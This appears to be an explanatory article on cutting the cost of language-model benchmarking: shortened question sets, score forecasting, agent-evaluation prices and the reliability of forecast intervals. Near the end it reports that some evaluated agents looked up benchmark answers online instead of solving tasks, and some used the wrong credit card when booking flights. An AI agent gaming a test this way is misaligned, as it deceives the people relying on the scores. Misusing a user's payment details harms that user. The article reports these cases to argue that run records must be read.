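Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al., *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025) re-estimates a model's ability after every answer, then asks the unused question that is most informative at that ability level. It ranked models more accurately than any baseline, and its scores fluctuated less from one training step to the next. Randomly chosen questions scored with item response theory came closer to Fluid Benchmarking as the number of questions grew. These comparisons cover ranking and stability, so they do not show how many points an estimated score is off.

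Adaptive tests suit someone who has to evaluate hundreds of versions of one model during training. They are less convenient for a forecast because each model answers different questions, so the forecaster has to use estimated abilities instead of raw percentages. The questions also cannot all run at the same time.

Adding up the information also assumes that only ability connects a model's answers. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that precision grows in proportion to the number of questions only if this is true. A model whose training data covered organic chemistry unusually well will do better on all organic chemistry questions than its ability implies, so the tenth such question adds less information than the first. The post therefore reduces the total information by a correction factor.

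### Eleven methods under the same rules

Developers tested these methods on different benchmarks and models, so the reported errors are hard to compare. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests 11 methods on the same 19 benchmarks, each with question-by-question results for at least 84 models. Every method could use the reference models' complete results but only 50 answers from each new model. The paper measures error as the average absolute gap between estimated and true scores, and repeats each experiment 100 times. It also reports tests with 100 and 200 questions.

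In one version of the test, a random three quarters of the models served as reference models and the rest were treated as new. In the other, the weaker half served as reference models and the best 30% were treated as new, which more closely resembles evaluating next year's model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for eight of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | 100 | 200 | Stronger models, 50 questions | 100 | 200 |
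|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| random questions, regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, item response theory only | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
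| tinyBenchmarks, with clusters | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| random questions, corrected average | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Among similar models, 50 random questions predict the full score surprisingly well when a regression replaces the plain average. The regression is fitted with one row per reference model and estimates the full score from the separate results on the 50 questions. It lowers the error from 4.8 to 2.9 points, and using the best of 10,000 random sets lowers it only to 2.7. Anchor Points selects its questions carefully but takes a weighted average of the results, and it does no better than random sampling. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that the choice of questions matters much less than the method of turning answers into a score.

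That conclusion fits the results for 50 questions best. With 200 questions, tinyBenchmarks has slightly lower errors than regression on random questions. Its error of 2.1 points with 100 questions also agrees well with the 2024 claim, as long as the new models resemble the old ones.

In the paper's averages, regression on 50 questions is off by 2.9 points, while a plain average over 100 random questions is off by 3.3. These results don't quite support the paper's further claim that plain random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even among similar models.

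When the new models are stronger than the reference models, the regression is off by 13.6 points, about three times the error of the plain average. Using four times as many questions reduces the error only to 11.1 points, so noise from the small number of questions cannot be the main cause. A more likely cause is that almost no reference model answers the hardest questions correctly. Because the reference models' results on these questions hardly differ, the regression gives the questions almost no weight, and a strong model's correct answers barely raise its predicted score. tinyBenchmarks is much more accurate than the regression, but still slightly less accurate than the plain average.

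Only the corrected average beats the plain average in both versions of the test. This method, called augmented inverse propensity weighting, fits a separate regression for each new model. The regression has one row per question and uses the reference models' results on that question to predict whether the new model gets it right. The estimate is

A + (1 − n/N)(P_rest − P_asked)

where A is the share of the n asked questions that the model got right, N is the number of questions in the benchmark, and P_rest and P_asked are the average predictions for the unasked and the asked questions. Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 questions right, out of a benchmark of 1,000. If the regression predicts 60% on average for those 50 and 55% for the other 950, the sample was probably a little easy, and the estimate drops to 55.25%. If the reference models' results are useless for predicting the new model's,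 the regression predicts about the same chance for every question. The correction is then close to zero, which leaves the plain average.

With 50 questions, the corrected average was more accurate than the plain one on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but only by 0.6 points on average. With 200 questions, the gain nearly disappeared. The gain also depends on how closely a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers matches those of the reference models. On the image benchmark ImageNet, the corrected average with 50 questions was more accurate overall than the plain average with 100, but less accurate for the models least like the reference models.

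This matters a lot for forecasts, which mostly concern stronger models. A shortened benchmark that relies on regression across models would measure existing models well but probably underestimate a new, stronger one by a wide margin. A plain or corrected average is safer for frontier models.

### A reply with better regressions

Bowyer and colleagues dispute the idea that the choice of questions hardly matters. Their method adds questions one at a time and picks the one with the highest ratio

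I(Xᵢ, Y) / average of I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over the questions j already chosen

Xᵢ stands for the reference models' results on question i, Y for their full scores, and I for mutual information. The ratio is high when a model's result on the question reveals a lot about its full score but little about its results on the questions already chosen. The regression also includes pairs of questions, so getting both right can count for more, or less, than the sum of the two.

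Tests of the new method used two public leaderboards, with 5% to 15% of each benchmark's questions and 15, 30 or 50 reference models. With 30 or 50 reference models, the method had lower errors and ranked models better than Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and regression on random questions. With 15, it could not reliably identify the informative questions, and tinyBenchmarks had lower errors. Clustering is safer when there is little data because it covers the whole range of difficulty, while the new method tends to select questions of medium difficulty.

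However, much of the gain comes from the regression. Bowyer and colleagues got comparable results when they applied the same regression to questions chosen with Anchor Points. On benchmarks with graded scores, such as ratings of a summary's quality, their own selection was not consistently better than searching through 10,000 random sets. This partly supports the view of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt that most of the benefit comes from the second step.

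The two teams agree about stronger models. The new method's estimates are too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on models far outside the range of the reference models. In their own test on stronger models, the corrected average performed best. They see their method as a tool for checking versions of a model during training, when the models are similar and evaluations are frequent. Their method's lead narrowed when they left out whole model families, but it remained the best overall.

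### Few reference models or different questions

Nobody has complete results from dozens of models for a benchmark that has just come out. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RepCore, which needs only ten reference models. With ten models, there are only 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so many of them have identical patterns.

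RepCore distinguishes questions by the reference models' hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes internally while producing an answer. It takes the final layer's numbers at the end of each answer and compresses them to 32 values, using a small network trained to predict whether the answer was right. Averaging these values over the ten reference models gives each question a position. RepCore then clusters the positions and selects the question nearest the centre of each cluster. To estimate a new model's full score, it fits a line that predicts the model's result on a question from the share of reference models that got it right.

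The next table gives the average error on new models, in percentage points, for three of the five benchmarks. SEED-Bench-2-Plus tests how well models understand images that contain text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Random | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks | RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
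| GSM8K | 50 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 10 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 50 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

RepCore is better at ranking models than at estimating their scores. Across these benchmarks and five test lengths, it ranked models best in 14 of 15 cases. Its error in estimating scores was lower than tinyBenchmarks' in eight cases, higher in six and equal in one. The main comparison does not include random questions with a fitted regression, the baseline that did well in the earlier test. The split into reference and new models was also random, so these errors do not apply to a new model stronger than the others.

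The hidden states have to come from open models, but the new model can be closed because it only has to answer questions. Ten full runs are still a lot if the benchmark is the costly target of a forecast with 12 reference models, because only two of those models would get the short version. Scales++ (2025), by Bean and colleagues, needs no earlier results because it describes each question by the mental skills needed to answer it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an average error of 2.9 points for Scales++ at an eighteenth of the cost.

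Sometimes plenty of results are available, but the models answered different questions. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, found this in Every Eval Ever, a public collection of evaluation results in which 59% of model pairs share no benchmark. Their method compares two models by their stored answers to similar questions, even if they have no questions in common. The similarity of two models is the average similarity of their answers, with more weight on pairs of answers to closely related questions. The method uses these similarities to place all the models on a map, then estimates a new model's score from its position and the other models' scores.

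The new method helps most when a model has answered very few questions. On 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, its average error with one question per task was 7.0 points, compared with 22.4 for the plain share of correct answers. With eight questions, the plain share was still off by 8.1 points. On 18 tasks from the HELM suite, the new method reduced the error with one question from 29.2 to 13.7 points, but with eight questions its error was 10.9 points, compared with 9.2 for the plain share. Combining the two estimates did better than either alone and reduced the error with eight questions to 7.3 points on HELM and 5.0 on Every Eval Ever.

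### How sampling error enters a forecast

Suppose a forecaster shortens a predictor benchmark to 100 questions and fits a line from the reference models' scores on it to their scores on the target benchmark. At 50% accuracy, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 5 points. It blurs the connection between the two benchmarks, and least squares responds by making the line flatter. On average, with many reference models, the estimated slope is

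true slope × V / (V + U)

where V is the variance of the true scores across reference models and U is the variance of the sampling error. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the fraction is 225/(225 + 25) = 0.90, so a true slope of 1 becomes 0.90. A new model whose true score is 30 points above the mean should also be 30 points above the mean on the target. The flattened line puts it at 27, which is 3 points too low.

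| Questions | Standard error | Estimated slope | Shortfall for a model 30 points above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.8 |

Using four times as many questions halves the standard error but cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size. Adding reference models doesn't reduce the shortfall, because each new model adds the same kind of noise.

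The calculation assumes a single predictor benchmark with many more questions than the sample, and a straight line that continues up to the new model. It also assumes that every reference model is tested on its own random questions, and that the errors are independent of one another and of the true scores. It uses the standard error at 50% accuracy for every model. For a model at 80% accuracy, the standard error with 100 questions is 4 points.

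It is better to give all models the same 100 questions than to draw new ones for each model, because the shortfall will usually be smaller. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers every score, and the regression's constant absorbs the part of this error that is equal for all models. The slope shrinks only because of error that differs between models, such as when one model happens to answer more of the chosen questions correctly than its full score would suggest.

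The forecast error also depends on which scores are noisy. Often the reference models have public scores from full runs, and the forecaster shortens the benchmark only for the new model. The slope then stays at 1 and the forecast is right on average, but it includes the new model's 5-point error in full. If instead the reference models get short runs and the new model gets a full run, the forecast is 3 points too low every time.

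The flatter line is the right one to use if every model is scored on the short version and the new model comes from the same population as the reference models. Very high scores on 100 questions are partly due to luck, and the true scores of those models are on average closer to the mean. But if the forecaster already has reason to think the new model is stronger than the rest, the flatter line makes the forecast too low on average. The forecaster can then divide the estimated slope by 0.90, which removes the shortfall on average but makes the forecast more sensitive to noise in the new model's own score.

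With several predictor benchmarks, sampling noise affects some capability scores much more than others. Suppose eight benchmarks all move together with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each has an independent sampling error of 5 points. The first component then has a true variance of 8 × 225 = 1,800 and a noise variance of 25, so its coefficient shrinks by only 1.4%. A smaller component, such as the difference between programming and general knowledge, might have a true variance of 25, equal to the noise variance, so its coefficient would shrink by half. A forecast that depends mainly on general capability can therefore use short predictor benchmarks, but one that depends on a specific skill needs more questions on that skill.

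Shortening the target benchmark adds noise to the scores to be forecast, which scatters the points more widely around a straight line but does not flatten it. If the reference models already lie about 5 points from the line, another 5 points of sampling error raise this to 7.1, making the fitted line about 1.4 times as uncertain.

### Whole benchmarks against scattered questions

With a fixed number of questions per model, a forecaster can run a few benchmarks in full or spread the questions over all of them. Smola compared these approaches using public question-by-question results for 395 models on the 57 MMLU subjects and five other benchmarks. He chose the whole benchmarks with cost-aware facility location and drew the scattered questions uniformly from all 28,659. He measured how well each method predicted the held-out models' scores on all 62 benchmarks.

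With 800 or more questions per model, running whole benchmarks predicted the scores significantly better than drawing questions uniformly. At 12,800 questions, R squared was 0.043 higher. One reason is that uniform drawing takes few questions from each subject. With 800 questions in total, it takes about three from an MMLU subject that has 100, far too few for a usable score. A subject run in full has no such sampling error, and its score helps predict the other subjects' scores because they are correlated.

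Whole benchmarks gain their advantage over scattered questions at smaller budgets if each benchmark also has a fixed overhead. Smola counted an extra 10 to 200 questions against the budget for each benchmark on which a model answered any questions. Whole benchmarks were then ahead at every budget large enough for at least one of them. With an overhead of 50 questions and a budget of 800, the overhead used up 94% of the budget for scattered questions.

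But uniform drawing is a weak baseline. Smola says that drawing many questions from a few benchmarks would do better, but he tested neither that nor any method based on item response theory. His result is a good reason not to spread questions thinly over dozens of benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about how well asking 100 questions from each of five well-chosen benchmarks would work.

This comparison is also one of the closest tests of shortened benchmarks inside a forecast, because it uses answers to a few questions to predict scores on many benchmarks. The other is by Helm and colleagues, who forecast a model's scores on tasks for which it had answered no questions. On average, each model had answered half the questions on half the tasks. With all the available models, their method had an error of 7.0 points on Every Eval Ever, compared with 9.6 for a method that filled in the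 score matrix from total scores alone. On HELM, the errors were nearly equal, at 10.4 and 10.5 points. Because the share of questions was fixed at one half, these results do not show how much of the error came from shortening the benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest combining question selection with their own predictor but treat the two as separate ways of saving. None of the three papers reports the comparison that a forecaster would most want. To make it, researchers would compute capability scores from shortened predictor benchmarks, use them to forecast a costly target for stronger held-out models, and compare the errors with those of the full fit. The results that Smola used are public, so researchers could run at least a version of this test on ordinary benchmarks without re-evaluating any models.

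## Evaluation cost against forecast error

Fewer reference models, fewer predictor benchmarks and fewer questions lower different parts of the cost, so the saving depends on which scores a forecaster still has to pay for. The total cost of a set of forecasts is

C = Σᵢ tᵢ + Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼpᵢⱼ + Σₖⱼ pₖⱼ

where i runs over the reference models, j over the predictor benchmarks and k over the new models. The price of running the target benchmark on reference model i is tᵢ, and the price of running predictor j on it is pᵢⱼ. The factor mᵢⱼ is 1 if that predictor score is missing and 0 if it is public. The last sum is the price of running the predictors on the new models.

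Any of the three sums can be zero. The first is zero when enough existing models have public scores on the target, which may not be the case for a new benchmark. The second is zero when the reference models' predictor scores are public, and the third is zero when the developer of the new model published its predictor scores at release. All three are zero for a forecaster who predicts a missing score in a public score matrix.

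The alternative is to run the target on the new models. If a target run costs t, the predictors cost P per model and the reference models' predictor scores are public, then forecasting n new models from r reference models is cheaper only if

n > r · t / (t − P)

Even if the predictors are free, forecasting saves benchmark runs only when there are more new models than reference models. For someone who wants scores for three new models on a new benchmark, running it on those three is better than running it on 12 reference models. Forecasting is worthwhile when many new models will follow, when the new model costs far more to run than the reference models, or when the forecaster has no access to the new model.

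### What agent evaluations cost

The best public prices come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models on the same agent benchmarks with the same software. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or $1.84 per attempt, with nine models and nine benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks down the leaderboard's prices for seven of the benchmarks:

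| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median price of a run | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | uses websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fixes problems in software projects | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | answers questions with web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode | writes scientific programs | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduces published research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
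| USACO | solves programming contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline | handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |

The median costs add up to $790 for one agent. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a full run at the same price per task would cost about $1,630.

Much of the spread in cost comes from the choice of model. On the SWE-bench tasks, the price per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33. Outside language models, testing one new architecture on The Well, a scientific benchmark,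 takes about 960 hours on an H100 graphics processor, according to the same article.

Some evaluations have no simple price. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, what its runs cost. METR replied that it keeps a model running in a scaffold until performance stops improving, and that it uses a lot of compute to be sure that it has. The cost of such a run is partly due to METR's caution, so it is a poor guide to what a cheaper test of the same model would cost.

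Prices also go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models. A forecaster can therefore pay much less by replacing an old reference model with a newer one of similar ability, but running the strongest new model may still be expensive.

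The cost formula leaves out staff time. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built their shared software. That much staff time can easily cost more than a dozen median-cost runs of GAIA.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants GAIA scores for 30 versions of a model, at the median price of $140 per run. The predictors are five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected from a list of cheap ones: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the programming test Aider Polyglot, and the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2026. At an illustrative price of 1 cent per question, enough for 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million, all 12,985 questions cost about $130 per model. The reference models' predictor scores are public.

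| Plan | GAIA runs | Predictor runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| run GAIA on all 30 versions | $4,200 | – | $4,200 |
| 47 reference models, full predictors | $6,580 | $3,896 | $10,476 |
| 12 reference models, full predictors | $1,680 | $3,896 | $5,576 |
| 12 reference models, 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions | $1,680 | $586 | $2,266 |
| 12 reference models, at most 100 questions per predictor | $1,680 | $129 | $1,809 |
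| public GAIA scores, 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions | – | $586 | $586 |

The plan with 47 reference models costs two and a half times as much as running GAIA on every version. Cutting the reference models to 12 is not enough to make forecasting worthwhile, because the predictor benchmarks cost almost as much per model as GAIA does. MMLU-Pro contains 93% of the predictors' questions, and cutting it to 1,000 questions saves $3,310. With 12 reference models, forecasting then costs less than running GAIA if there are at least 14 new models to evaluate. With 47 reference models, there must be at least 55.

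Cutting every predictor to 100 questions would not be worthwhile. It would save only another $457 in total, and it would raise the standard error on MMLU-Pro from about 1.5 points to 5 for a model that gets half the questions right.

Whether forecasting saves money depends heavily on prices. If the model reasons at length and each question costs 5 cents, the full predictor set costs $649 per model, over four times as much as GAIA. One GAIA run on an expensive model cost $2,829 (before discounts for repeated input). If predictor questions also cost 20 times as much for that model, the shortened set costs about $390. With 12 reference runs at $140 each, the forecast costs about $2,070, less than a single direct run. But a model that expensive is often stronger than all the reference models, and forecasts are least reliable for models outside the reference range.

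The next table sets the savings beside the errors that researchers have reported. The dollar amounts use the example's prices.

| Change | Saving | Error | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 to 12 reference models | $4,900 | typical miss rises from 7 to 11 points on GSM8K with chain of thought | agent benchmarks |
| 20 to 10 reference models | $1,400 | median error rises from 4.7 to 5.0 points on 23 benchmarks | new models stronger than the rest |
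| all MMLU-Pro questions to 1,000 | $3,310 | standard error of about 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro (calculated) | effect on a GAIA forecast |
| all other benchmarks to the five cheap ones | depends on the list | median error of 4.55 points over all benchmarks | GAIA by itself |

The first row comes from Ruan and colleagues and the second from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who hid ten scores on each benchmark and revealed some of the others. The median error was 5.8 points with five revealed scores, 5.0 with ten, 4.9 with 15 and 4.7 with 20. Adding reference models beyond the first ten therefore seems to help little. However, the hidden scores belonged to randomly chosen models, and scores on all the other benchmarks stayed visible. The GSM8K test, which extrapolated to stronger models, shows a larger loss of accuracy.

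The errors in the table cannot simply be added together, because they come from different predictors, benchmarks and error measures. Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring a cost curve, but they plot the error of a capability boundary against a budget counted in model parameters. Nobody has measured the error of a plan like the $2,266 one.

### Running fewer agent tasks

A forecaster could also shorten GAIA itself. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the most informative tasks, those solved in 30% to 70% of earlier agents' attempts. This rule keeps 82 of GAIA's 165 tasks and saves $70 of the median cost of $140. Across seven benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

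The short versions ranked agents in much the same order as the full benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.93 or more in three tests: with one agent held out, with a whole scaffold held out, and with agents forecast in the order in which they joined the leaderboard. Randomly chosen tasks did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but on others the result depended heavily on which tasks were drawn. On CORE-Bench Hard, random sets of 14 tasks gave correlations between 0.59 and 0.91.

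Estimates of the actual scores were much less reliable. With one agent held out, the best selection method for each benchmark reached an average R squared of 0.90. This fell to 0.65 for a new scaffold and to 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents were held out. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best method was picked after the fact. On Online Mind2Web, R squared was negative for a new scaffold, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

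This way of shortening a benchmark suits the final comparison of new models better than fitting the regression, which needs the reference models' scores and not just their order. It also saves little at the start, because five to ten agents have to run on every task before the pass rates are known. If ten of the 12 reference models run all of GAIA and two run the short version, the cost falls only from $1,680 to about $1,540. The rule fails where few tasks have middling pass rates, as in SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks qualified.

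### What developers can do

Developers have three advantages. They can test every checkpoint (an intermediate version saved during training). They keep the answers to individual questions, so they can use question-selection methods that don't work with total scores alone. They can also use the same prompts and software each time, which removes differences between test software, and repeat runs show how much noise remains.

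Checkpoints are less useful as reference models because versions of one model differ mainly in general strength. Models from other developers, run in the same setup, would also differ in other ways.

Developers can also train small models to forecast a large model's performance before training it. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They used these models to forecast the performance of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models had the same architecture and mixture of training data as the two larger ones but used less than 1% of their combined compute.

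The forecast takes two steps. The first predicts the task loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the text of the correct answers:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters stand for constants fitted to the small models. The second step turns the loss into accuracy with a sigmoid:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

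Loss improves smoothly even in models too small to answer many questions correctly, so small models' losses are useful for forecasting. When Bhagia and colleagues left out loss and predicted accuracy directly from parameter count (N) and training tokens (D), the average error exceeded 30 points for both target models.

With both steps, the forecasts were within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tasks. Over all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The two ARC science tests had some of the largest errors. Tasks whose loss fluctuated most between a small model's last checkpoints also tended to have the worst forecasts, so a developer can use this fluctuation to anticipate some of the poor forecasts.

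The ladder used 5.2 × 10²¹ operations. At an illustrative 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and $2 per processor-hour, this takes about 3,600 hours and costs about $7,200, slightly more than the cost of the 47 GAIA runs in the example. That is cheap compared with training the target models, but expensive for someone who only wants the score of a finished model.

The method also covers a narrow kind of multiple-choice score, which treats the answer whose text has the lowest loss as the model's choice. It uses this score because picking a letter from a list of options is too hard for models below several billion parameters. Small models would presumably score near zero on long agent tasks, and the published test stopped before the later training stages that turn a base model into a useful agent.

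Researchers have since tried to forecast performance on harder tasks and to use fewer training runs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2026 study by Koh and colleagues that uses a small proxy model to predict the reasoning performance of larger ones. Choosing training runs one at a time or stopping them early could further reduce the compute a ladder needs, but neither method was tested on the OLMo ladder.

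### What outsiders have to work with

An outside forecaster can avoid most evaluation costs by using public scores, but has little control over how they were produced. In the BenchPress matrix, scores for the same benchmark can come from runs with different prompts, reasoning effort, software and benchmark versions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept this and describe their forecasts as estimates based on the public record, which may differ from the results of a controlled test.

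Agent scores are especially hard to pool. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their nine models with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. They also report that some providers changed the model behind a name without notice, so an outsider's predictor scores and a later target score may come from different models.

For a sparse public matrix, forecast error depends on the prediction method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried the method of Ruan and colleagues on their own data. With the eight best-covered benchmarks as predictors, its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. When they filled in the whole matrix first, the error rose to 12.2 points. They still consider the older method better suited to forecasting the performance of a model stronger than all the others, which is often what an outsider wants to do.

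GPT-5.5 also guessed the hidden scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it could see the names of models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it could not. Much of its advantage therefore came from what it already knew about the models, possibly including the scores themselves. It will not have that knowledge about models released after its training.

A more realistic test for outsiders covers 27 models, each forecast only from models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points when the forecaster knew one score of the new model, 4.8 with five scores and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos again count known scores as forecasts with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the matrix. With ten of them known, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 scores that were actually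 forecast, which explains its reported error of 0.5 points. The figure for five known scores is much less distorted. The median model in this test has 34 scores, and for such a model that figure is roughly the 43rd percentile of the errors on scores that were actually forecast.

### Trust probabilities and 90% intervals

Whether to rely on a forecast depends on its own likely error, which can be far from the median. BenchPress estimates this error in two ways. It gives a trust probability, which is the chance that the true score lies within a chosen number of points of the forecast, and a 90% interval, which should contain the true score nine times out of ten.

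Both start from a risk score. To build it, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hide known scores, forecast them, and train a small neural network to predict the size of each error. Some of the network's inputs measure how much the forecast changes when the predictor's settings change and how far 12 other prediction methods disagree with it. The others describe the available data, such as how many scores the model and the benchmark have, how widely the benchmark's scores vary, and how closely the model and the benchmark each track their most similar counterpart.

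To estimate the trust probability, they group the hidden scores by risk and calculate the share of forecasts in each group that fall within the chosen tolerance. If 70% of the forecasts with similar risk were within 5 points, the trust probability for 5 points is 70%. They smooth these shares so that a higher risk never gives a higher probability.

The interval uses conformal prediction, a method that sets the width from past errors without assuming a particular distribution. They divide each past error by its risk score and find q, the value that 90% of these ratios do not exceed. The interval is then

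forecast ± q × risk

For example, if q is 3 and a new forecast has a risk of 4.5, the interval extends 13.5 points in each direction. The value of q is computed from all parts of the data except the one that contains the forecast, to keep the test fair.

The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a forecast of 60% means roughly 46% to 74%. This is much less reassuring than a median error of 4.6 points. If all the errors followed one normal distribution with that median error, the intervals would be about 22 points wide, so large misses are probably more common than they would be under that distribution.

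The risk score is better at sorting forecasts than at narrowing the intervals. The median error was 1.8 points among the fifth of forecasts with the lowest risk, and 2.5 points among the lowest two fifths. But using both groups of inputs instead of disagreement alone narrowed the 90% intervals only from 27.4 to 27.0 points. Revealing more scores on the target benchmark narrowed the intervals more. In the test with between 5 and 20 revealed scores, the median width of the 80% intervals fell from 32 to 23 points, and they contained the true score very close to 80% of the time.

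The 90% coverage applies to the matrix as a whole, so intervals may be too narrow for some benchmarks or kinds of model and too wide for others. The calibration hides only half of each model's known scores, and it does not reproduce the case of a new model that is stronger than every model in the matrix. In that case, the true coverage could be well below 90%. None of the inputs would directly reveal leaked test questions or an unusual test setup. Because the intervals are calibrated on published scores, they also cannot correct for developers reporting results from their most favourable settings.

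### Screening checkpoints and crossing thresholds

A median error of 4 points is small enough for some decisions but not for others. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 5.9 points. Forecasts for two unrelated models whose true scores are 10 points apart would then put them in the wrong order about 12% of the time.

Checkpoints of the same model should be easier to rank, since they share most of what makes the model depart from the usual pattern. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between their forecast errors, the chance of ranking two checkpoints in the wrong order falls to about 0.4% for a gap of 10 points, but is still 39% for a gap of 1 point. Forecasts are therefore useful for ruling out clearly weaker checkpoints, but not for choosing between nearly equal ones.

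A developer should also keep more candidates than it finally needs. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used forecasts to pick the top 10% of models on each benchmark, they found 72% of the models that were actually in that group. For the top 30%, they found 84%. In the GAIA example, running the benchmark on the nine of 30 versions with the highest forecasts would cost another $1,260.

If a rule requires extra safeguards for any model scoring at least 50%, a model with a forecast score of 47% has about a 31% chance of reaching that threshold, and one with a forecast of 40% has about a 5% chance. The 5% figure is optimistic because it assumes normally distributed errors. With a 90% interval 27 points wide, the forecast would have to be about 36.5% for the chance to be 5%.

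The choice between forecasting and running the benchmark can then be put as a comparison of costs. Running it is worthwhile if

price of the run < chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision

provided that the run would settle the matter. With a 31% chance of error, a $140 run is worth buying if a mistake would cost more than about $460. With a 5% chance, the mistake would have to cost about $3,000. Wrongly leaving out safeguards will usually cost far more than either, so a developer should run the benchmark even when the forecast is fairly far from the threshold.

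A single run may not show whether a model has reached a threshold. If the threshold is meant to reflect ability on tasks of that kind, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is 3.9 percentage points with GAIA's 165 tasks and 7.1 with 50. When a score is close to the threshold, the evaluator needs repeated runs or more tasks, and a reliable answer costs several times as much as a single run.

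### What a forecast cannot reveal

Even a perfectly accurate forecast of a benchmark score doesn't show how the agent behaved. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the records of their agent runs and found that some agents had looked for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Others had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. The team also found leaked data in one scaffold for TAU-bench, which invalidated that scaffold's results after they had already paid for the runs.

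Forecasts also depend on familiar patterns continuing, so they are likely to miss exceptions. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the HAL comparisons. A regression fitted to benchmarks where more reasoning helps would probably have forecast an increase.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos anticipate this objection. They reply that their analysis only identifies scores that other scores can currently predict, and that the benchmarks themselves may still be needed. Running a benchmark can show where a model fails, whether it has seen the test data and how it handles new kinds of data, and the results influence what developers try to improve. The reply is fair, but they concede the main point, that the savings are available only to someone who needs only the score. A developer looking for dangerous or unusual behaviour still has to run the tasks and read the records.

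Such a developer can still use the forecast as a check. If a model scores 85% on a benchmark where its forecast interval was 46% to 74%, leaked questions or a scoring error could explain the gap, and the records of that run are a good place to start looking.

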